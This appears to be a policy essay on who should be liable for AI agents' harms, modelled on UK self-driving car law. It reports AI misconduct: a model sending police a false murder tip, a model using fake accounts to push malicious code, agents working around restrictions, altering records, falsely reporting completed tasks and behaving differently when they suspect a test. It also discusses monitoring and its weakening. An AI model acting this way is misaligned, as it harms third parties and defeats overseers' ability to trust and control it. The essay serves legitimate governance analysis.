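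A larger problem arises if liability depends on a level that the developer chooses. Interface hopes that developers will add controls, such as approval for payments, to reduce their liability. Some would probably add useful ones, but others could add an "approve" button that the employee has no real chance of using well, which would make her employer liable again. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that needs a simple approval can be about as risky as one that needs none.

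The Act still lets a carmaker leave the driver responsible by selling driver assistance instead of a self-driving feature. But the carmaker can't get the benefits of authorisation for a car that needs constant watching, and from January 2027 it can't market such a car as self-driving. A similar restriction could stop a software firm from marketing a purchasing agent as autonomous if its terms require a human to check every order.

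Interface also acknowledges that no authority approves agents for use, so users still need to choose them carefully. It adds that if the law excused users completely, some might deploy agents recklessly because somebody else would pay.

*A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems* (Stamp, 2025) keeps more of the British structure. Its general model has an authorised company that vouches for the system and answers for it when it runs autonomously, a user-in-charge with immunity, a clear handover between the two, and an independent agency to investigate incidents. The model has no licensed operator, so it leaves open who should respond to the alerts from 60 unattended agents.

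Stamp's main argument is that a company has a strong reason to disclose information when it needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a product. But after an accident, she argues, a large technology company may be able to influence the officials who investigate it, as she believes Uber did in Arizona.

She also argues that if Uber's car had been authorised under a law like Britain's, Rafaela Vasquez would have had immunity. But Uber's car would have failed the self-driving test. Likewise, calling the garden centres' employee a user-in-charge would mean little if nobody had tested whether the agent could work without her.

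Stamp says her model works best where the parties are easy to identify and national law can reach them. She excludes autonomous ships and weapons. The parties behind an AI agent are often much harder to identify than those behind a car.

### Can one company answer for an agent?

The laboratory knows its model's weaknesses but not that somebody will use the model to buy chlorine. The software firm knows something about the garden trade but may be smaller and less technically skilled than the laboratory. The chain knows its own storerooms but not the model's flaws. Reed and colleagues use this kind of supply chain to argue that no single party knows everything relevant, and that holding one party responsible for everything would punish it for things it can't know or control.

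FiveAI made a similar objection about cars in a consultation response that Stamp quotes. It said that the responsible company would depend on information from many sources, and that its senior managers couldn't know every part of the system intimately. Parliament still required a single company to be responsible. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* explains that this is the company that puts the vehicle forward for authorisation.

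The same answer could work for agents. If the software firm applied, the regulator would know whom to ask about the chlorine without first working out who was most at fault. The firm would need test results and warnings from the laboratory before it could safely vouch for the agent. Laboratories that shared this information would gain customers, but if every major laboratory refused, a small firm could do little.

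Regulators can strengthen the smaller party's position. Reed and colleagues describe how the Financial Conduct Authority makes financial firms obtain promises from the companies that run their computer systems, such as promises to disclose important changes and give the regulator access to data. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial customers. A rule for purchasing agents might have a similar effect, though garden centres have less bargaining power than banks. Reed and colleagues also expect suppliers to resist making such promises for agents because agents' behaviour is so hard to predict.

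An agent can change after approval much more easily than a car can. The laboratory may replace the model, the software firm may add a tool, and the chain may rewrite the agent's instructions in plain English. Rewriting instructions is a normal way to use an agent, unlike tampering with a car's sensors, which is plainly misuse.

Jenkins and colleagues want any system for allocating responsibility to specify who monitors an agent after launch, who can suspend its approval and which updates require a new certificate. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, a change to an agent's technical specification or working environment could invalidate its certificate, although small changes might get a quicker review. If this rule were applied strictly, the software firm could have to return to the certifying body each time a customer connected the agent to a new supplier's website.

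Approving a range of settings would probably be better. The software firm would be responsible for anything the agent did within that range, and whoever deliberately took the agent outside it would be responsible for the result. The firm should have to lock the most dangerous settings where it can, because a warning buried in its terms could leave the chain responsible without realising it.

**Openly released models.** Anyone can download an openly released model and run their own copy. The laboratory may not know who is using it and can't recall the copies. The software firm could still apply for approval, with the advantage that the laboratory couldn't change the firm's copy without asking. But the firm might have nobody to ask for missing test results or a repair, so it would have to be able to do that work itself.

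If the garden centres' own IT staff built the agent from free components, there would be no software firm to apply for approval. The chain would have to apply itself or use the agent without the protections that approval brings.

**Several agents.** Suppose the chlorine came from a supplier whose selling agent offered a discount that expired in one minute, and the chain's agent accepted it. Each agent did roughly what its owner wanted. The chain's software firm could answer for the offers its agent accepts, and the supplier's software firm for the offers its agent makes, just as each company answers for how its own car drove when two self-driving cars collide.

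To take on that role, a company would have to show that its agent could cope with bad instructions from outside. Shapira and colleagues saw agents obey people who didn't own them and spread unsafe practices to one another.

Separate responsibility works less well when the harm comes from many agents behaving alike. Reed and colleagues warn that agents trained on similar data may settle on the same strategy without any agreement between their owners. If the agents of 50 retailers all stocked up on chlorine in the same hot week, public pools might run out even though every order was sensible. No company would have broken its duty, and perhaps only a regulator watching the whole market could spot the problem in time.

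### Shared duties or a default holder

Sharing duties would stop a large laboratory from leaving them all to a small software firm. Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the agent primarily responsible but also regulate its suppliers. Britain has a similar arrangement in finance. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if its failure could threaten the financial system. The supplier must then assess its own risks, test its response to emergencies and submit to annual reviews. Reed and colleagues expect the major model suppliers to become candidates for designation.

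Companies can share liability for compensation more easily than responsibility for safety work. If the laboratory and the software firm are jointly liable to the neighbour, one can pay now and the two can settle how to divide the bill later. But if both have a duty to check a new version of the model, each may assume the other has done it. A single company should therefore be responsible for making sure each check happens, even if several might have to pay compensation when it doesn't.

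A default holder would be responsible when nobody else clearly is. Krook suggests treating the user as the agent's "keeper", on the model of the Animals Act 1971. A keeper who knew that the agent was dangerous and lost control of it would be responsible for the harm. Krook recognises that this doesn't help when the agent had never behaved dangerously before. The chlorine order may have been such a case.

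*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility because each party in the chain chooses whether to accept what the previous one offers. This is simple, but it assumes that the owner can make an informed choice. A small garden centre can turn down a purchasing agent, but it can't examine the agent's underlying model.

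British law on self-driving cars suggests a model for AI agents in which one party is responsible by default and another can apply to take on the role. If nobody has obtained authorisation for a car's self-driving feature, the person using it is still the driver. Likewise, the garden-centre chain could remain responsible for its agent unless a software firm had obtained approval and taken on the role. Somebody would then always be responsible, and software firms would have a reason to apply if customers would pay more for an approved agent. None of the proposals discussed here sets out this exact rule.

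### Other ways to allocate the cost

Parliament could instead make the chain *strictly liable*, meaning that it would have to compensate the neighbour even if it had taken reasonable care. The chain chose to use the agent and profits from it, and the neighbour can easily identify the chain. Strict liability would also give the chain a strong reason to choose a safe agent. But a small shop may be unable to tell safe agents from dangerous ones, and liability for one serious accident could bankrupt it.

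A narrower rule would remove much of the unfairness to the neighbour. The chain is vicariously liable for a careless human buyer but not for an agent. The law could make the chain pay whenever an agent places an order that would have been careless from a human buyer. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators should expect AI to perform at least as well as a human in the same situation, and cite the Act's comparison with careful and competent drivers. Using that standard in the neighbour's claim goes further than their suggestion, but the neighbour would not have to explain what went wrong inside the model.

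Making developers liable would put pressure on the companies that can fix the agent for everyone. The software firm could add one storage check and protect hundreds of customers. It is less clear what the laboratory should have done, because it didn't know about the storeroom and had no particular reason to expect anyone to buy chlorine. If the laboratory had to pay for every mistake its customers' agents made, it might restrict access to its models or stop releasing them openly.

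Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the chlorine case, these criteria point to different parties. The chain and the software firm were best placed to prevent the order, but the laboratory may have the most money.

Compulsory insurance would help with that mismatch, because a small business could pay a premium instead of risking bankruptcy. Insurers might also charge less for agents that refuse unusual orders. But insurers can price motor insurance using long records of similar accidents, and they have much less data on agents. Agents are also harder to count than cars, since one business might run a thousand copies for an hour, so it would probably be easier to insure the business than each agent.

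*The Agent Economy* (2026), a more speculative paper about agents that trade using blockchains, proposes making each agent's sponsor liable at first, then relying more on insurance and on money the agent puts up as security. Mukherjee and Chang explain that under Roman law a master could similarly give a slave a fund to trade with, and was then generally liable only up to its value, unless he had ordered the transaction himself. A cap like this suits a supplier who can check the size of the fund before dealing with an agent, but it would be unfair to the neighbour, who never chose to deal with one.

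Leaving everything to contracts and the courts would cost the state least. Judges can adapt to new facts, and under the method Mukherjee and Chang offer, a court would look at what the agent was pursuing, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, then trace each of these to the people who made the relevant choices. In the chlorine case, it would trace them to the chain's instruction to buy cheaply and the software firm's failure to include a storage check.

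But the neighbour would need the money and patience to sue, and the software firm may hold the evidence. Contracts between the companies can divide the costs, but they won't necessarily lead anyone to check the agent. Nor will they necessarily leave a record of whether anyone did, a problem Farrag and Saber found with coding tools.

| Design | Who has the strongest reason to take care | Effect on small firms | Cost to the state |
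| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British-style roles | The software firm and the operator | Approval and licensing may be expensive | High |
| Strict liability for deployers | The garden-centre chain | One large claim could ruin a shop | Low |
| Developer liability | The software firm and the laboratory | Protects shops but may drive out small developers | Low |
| Compulsory insurance | Depends on how well insurers price the risk | Predictable premiums, if anyone offers cover | Moderate |
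| Contract and courts | Whoever expects to be sued or has accepted the risk | Large suppliers set the terms | Lowest at first |

These designs can be combined. Self-driving cars, for example, will have an authorised company, compulsory insurance and ordinary product liability. Mistakes by purchasing agents, such as a mistaken order for compost, are mostly too minor to justify a new regulator. For most of these agents, it is probably best to make the deployer liable by the standard of a careful human buyer, with insurance and a right to recover money from suppliers.

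### What would a regulator cost?

British-style approval makes more sense for agents that can hurt people or cause very large losses. Even these agents would be harder for a regulator to approve than cars, because a carmaker may sell thousands of cars of one type, while a software firm's customers may each give the agent different tools and instructions. The regulator couldn't examine every combination, so it would have to approve a standard version with fixed limits.

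It would also need a standard for judging agents. Traffic law and the Highway Code describe much of what a good driver does, but no equivalent code covers purchasing, managing email and writing software. A regulator could start with one activity that already has detailed rules, such as buying hazardous chemicals, and compare the agent with a competent human buyer. This would leave out most agents, but avoid a general licence that gave little indication of whether an agent was suitable for any particular job.

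Fees would probably favour large companies. A laboratory could afford to prepare hundreds of pages of evidence, while a five-person software firm might give up or sell itself to the laboratory. A regulator could charge small firms less and publish standard tests, but it shouldn't accept weaker evidence from them, because a small firm's agent can order as much chlorine as a large company's.

Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators can find enough experts. They suggest that regulation might require the major AI providers to analyse risks across the whole system, because the providers employ the people who can do it. This would save public money, but it would also give the companies more of the influence over regulators that worries Stamp. Another reason to treat the suggestion with caution is that Microsoft, a major AI supplier, funded the research. If providers did the analysis, the regulator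 would need at least enough staff to repeat some of the tests and recognise when a company had left something out.

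## When could the overseer of an AI agent fairly be excused?

A user-in-charge will be able to read on the motorway without risking prosecution for the car's driving, because the authorities will already have decided that the car does not need watching there. The employee who oversees the garden centres' purchasing agent might want the same protection, but granting it fairly would require comparable proof that the agent does not need watching.

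The excuse would also have to cover more than prosecution, because this employee has more to fear from dismissal. If she were a pharmacist or a solicitor, her professional regulator could penalise her too. A useful excuse would stop her employer, prosecutors and any regulator from penalising her for what the agent did by itself, while leaving injured people free to claim against the companies.

Five features of vehicle law make the bargain work, and each has a rough counterpart for agents.

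| Condition | For a car | For a purchasing agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded tasks | Authorised locations and circumstances | Permitted goods, suppliers, sums and computer systems |
| Standard of work | A careful and competent driver | A competent human buyer |
| Forbidden outcomes | Traffic infractions | For example, more chlorine than a branch can store |
| Record | When the feature was on | When the agent was acting alone |
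| Call for help and safe stop | Transition demand, then a controlled stop | A message to the employee, then a held or cancelled order |

### A bounded set of tasks

Whoever writes down what an agent may do can easily leave something out. In July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police a tip. The model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, though the website gave none.

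A clear task doesn't necessarily confine a capable agent either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

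Sometimes the boundary doesn't exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

These cyber incidents happened in hacking tests with the usual safeguards off, so they are poor evidence of how often a purchasing agent would stray, but they strongly suggest that describing a task in writing does not confine an agent to it. The garden centres could confine their agent with separate software that gives it an order form, a list of suppliers and a spending limit, but no web browser. Companies can build this today for narrow jobs, but it is much harder to confine an agent that needs the open web to do its job.

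### The standard of a competent person

AI agents have no equivalent of driving examiners, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a widely used measure called the *time horizon*. It is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

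This is rapid progress, but a 50% success rate is too low to justify excusing a supervisor. Models also do worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The measurements are getting less certain, because once models can do nearly all the tasks in a set, the results depend more on how researchers analyse them. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and for older ones by less. Harder tasks help, but having skilled people spend days on each one for comparison is expensive.

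A regulator deciding whether to excuse the employee needs to know how often the agent gets a routine order wrong compared with a good human buyer, not the hardest thing the model can do. The software firm could give the agent and the buyer the same thousand past orders and have experts mark the results without knowing whose they were. This would work for jobs with many similar cases and fairly clear right answers, but less well for an agent that negotiates with suppliers or chooses new products, because competent buyers disagree about those decisions.

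### Agents that suspect a test

Good test results are reassuring only if the agent behaves the same way in use. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI model might also behave differently in tests, even if nobody designed it to.

Recent models often consider the possibility that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of cases in alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

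A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

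One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Telling a model about a test is also different from letting it suspect one on its own.

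This uncertainty makes it hard to know whether models are improving. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers investigated the AISI incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of being tested.

When a model seems to suspect a test, a sensible regulator would give full weight to a failure and less weight to a pass. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasoned that it was in a simulation. The regulator could also require a trial on real work, such as routine compost orders, which an agent would have little reason to suspect were a test. Auditors could then check a random sample of the orders.

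### A list of forbidden outcomes

Parliament could define traffic infractions briefly because traffic law already sets out what drivers must not do. A similar definition for agents would miss many of the things they might do wrong because it would exclude offences that depend on a guilty mind. Fraud requires dishonesty, and in England wasting police time requires knowingly making a false report. So if Claude had sent its murder tip to an English police force, the tip would not have been an infraction under such a definition.

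Somebody would therefore have to write a list for each kind of work. The list should name outcomes, because an agent may find a method that nobody thought to ban. A rule against giving false information to a public authority would have covered the web form, as well as an email or phone call. The garden centres' list might include storing too many hazardous goods, paying anyone who isn't a supplier and disclosing customers' data.

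The list should also forbid getting around a control, even if nobody is hurt. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some cases involved American government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. A list limited to serious harm would therefore have missed them, even though they are a useful warning that a boundary might not hold next time.

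Baum and colleagues point out that some harms build up from actions that look harmless one at a time. Suppose the purchasing agent gradually moves every order to the cheapest supplier. No single order is a mistake, but if that supplier goes bankrupt in April, all 60 branches could run out of stock in their busiest season. The list would need limits on totals and trends as well as on individual orders. A regulator could write such a list for purchasing, but not for an assistant that does whatever its user asks.

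### A record of who was in charge

A car's self-driving feature is either on or off, but an employee and an AI agent can each decide parts of the same task. The agent might draft an order, the employee might change the quantity and the agent might then choose the supplier. The record therefore has to show who decided each part, what permissions the agent had, which version of the model was running and when the agent asked for help. Ordinary software can log all of this, so this condition is the easiest to meet.

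The agent must not be able to change the log. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could edit any file in their workspace, including their memory and operating instructions. In several cases, the agents reported finishing a task when the computer's state showed they had not. Anthropic has published test cases in which agents altered records and mislabelled transcripts.

Somebody also has to read the log. Anthropic first looked for cyber incidents in about 141,000 transcripts and found three. Its search had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, so it didn't discover a fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

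Philadelphia police learned of the false murder tip nearly twelve weeks after it was submitted, when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police found the tip marked as spam, so it had not misled detectives, but they called the delay "unacceptable".

A delay like this is dangerous for people the agent might harm, but it matters less to the employee if the log survives. She only has to show that the agent was acting alone and had not called her, while the software firm has to explain why the agent made the mistake. But she needs her own access to the log, because the software firm and her employer may both find it convenient to blame her.

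### Asking for help and stopping safely

If nobody takes over a self-driving car, it can slow down and put on its hazard lights. Under the government's draft safety principles, the car should recognise its limits and have a strategy for when it might exceed them. Recognising limits and stopping safely are both harder for an AI agent.

By the time an agent stops, it may already have done damage that can't be undone. Nobody can unsend a message to the police, and a bank may be unable to recover a payment once a fraudster has moved it. Stopping halfway can also cause harm. An agent that stops while moving customer records between two databases might leave some records in both and others in neither.

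Developers can reduce this risk by creating good places for the agent to stop. The agent could do the reversible steps first, keep copies of whatever it deletes, and hold messages and payments for an hour before sending them. It could then call a person before any irreversible step.

No single deadline, like a car's ten seconds, would suit every request from an AI agent. A supplier's discount might expire in one minute, while a question about next month's tulip bulbs can wait until Monday. The approval would need to specify how long the agent waits for an answer to each type of request and what it does if nobody responds. For most purchases, the agent can let the offer expire.

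Some agents have no safe action to fall back on when nobody answers their request for help. Suppose an agent that protects a hospital's computers detects an intruder at 3 a.m. If it waits, the intruder may steal patients' records, but if it disconnects the network, doctors may be unable to read them. Britain would not authorise a car that was safe only if a person responded in time, and by the same reasoning the agent's overseer would not be excused.

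Shapira and colleagues found that an agent may not recognise when a task is beyond its competence, so it may not know to ask for help. In most of the behaviour in Anthropic's October report, Claude did not ask for help. The company, quoted in Fortune, called this behaviour "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

An agent that can recognise a danger may still not act on it. In simulated versions of the AISI incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

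The safest stop therefore doesn't rely on the agent's judgement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate automated checker, called a classifier, that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This is close to a controlled stop, and the human doesn't have to notice the problem first.

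Such a system works only as well as it detects trouble. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For now, a safe stop is realistic mainly for agents whose actions somebody can delay or reverse. The purchasing agent comes close to meeting this condition, because many suppliers will cancel an order before they dispatch it.

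### Would narrow approvals solve the problem?

If a regulator can't test everything a general-purpose agent might do, it could instead approve the agent only for a particular task in a particular setting. Ministers could authorise a car's self-driving feature for motorways without deciding how well it would drive on a farm track. Similarly, a regulator could approve an agent to reorder non-hazardous stock through one company's purchasing system. Testers could use real orders, the list of forbidden outcomes would be short, and unrelated abilities, such as giving legal advice, wouldn't matter.

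Changing the setting can make a capable model safer to use. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident. It then tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing.

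The argument against narrow approvals is that an agent given a narrow job keeps its other abilities. A car approved for motorways can't open an email account, but a purchasing agent built on a general model might if it can reach a web browser. Mythos 5 had the narrow job of retrieving one piece of data from a simulated network, and it still ended up attacking real people.

Narrow approvals may also be unpopular, because businesses want agents partly to handle unexpected work. If the garden centres need a new approval before their agent can query an invoice, they may switch to an unapproved agent and have the employee watch it. The software firm's customers might also no longer want the approved model if approval took a year, because time horizons could double three times in that time.

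Narrow approvals could still work if they depended on what the agent can access. The regulator would approve a list of systems and actions, and separate software would enforce it. The purchasing agent with an order form and no browser could qualify. An assistant with a browser, an email account and control of a computer could not, even with narrow instructions, because it might use those tools for almost anything. Many popular agents are like this, so few overseers would be excused at first.

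### What the overseer owes without an excuse

Most overseers would still have to watch their agents, but it would be unfair to expect more of them than people can do. Anthropic's testers rejected fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, so if an employee misses one, that is weak evidence that she was careless. Anyone judging her should compare her with an attentive person who had the same screen, number of requests and time for each request.

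The overseer should still be responsible for what she can control. She should learn the agent's limits, respond to its requests during her shift, stop it when it behaves strangely, and tell her employer when she can't keep up. If she turned off a safeguard or approved requests without opening them, she should not be able to use human nature as an excuse.

Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets the agent's rules must answer for what it does, even if they were not at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They mean moral answerability, which need not involve legal punishment. This seems fair for the professor in their example, who sets the rules for her own email agent. But the garden centres' employee may have had no say in the rules, and in that case her manager should answer for them.

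They also identify four ways in which this kind of oversight can fail. At the garden centres, responsibility for them might fall as follows:

- *Specification*: if nobody wrote a rule about storage, the manager who set the rules should answer.
- *Translation*: if somebody entered the limit as 500 tubs when it should have been 50, whoever set up the agent should answer.
- *Compliance*: if the agent had the right limit and ignored it, the software firm should answer.
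- *Inspection*: if nobody reviewed the week's orders, the employee should answer, provided she had the time and access to do it. Otherwise, her employer should.

### What the employer owes the overseer

The employer chooses the agent and decides how many requests the employee must handle. As well as safe working hours and the authority to stop the agent, it should give her:

- notice whenever the agent's model, permissions or limits change;
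- a colleague to take calls when she is off duty;
- access to the log, including after she leaves the job;
- legal help if somebody sues her or her professional regulator investigates her.

The overseer should also never have to certify that she checked something she had no means of checking. Her signature would protect the company and put her in the "moral crumple zone", where she takes the blame for failures she had little control over.

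Employers should also be willing to restrict the agent when its safeguards fail. Bot Mutiny reports that after Anthropic discovered its models' unintended actions, it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". An employee at a garden-centre chain would find it hard to insist on a similar restriction if her manager wanted the shelves full for the bank holiday weekend.

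That is a good reason to put the employer's duties in law. British health and safety law already requires employers to provide safe systems of work, so far as is reasonably practicable. Parliament could create a similar duty for the oversight of AI agents, even before any regulator is ready to approve an agent.
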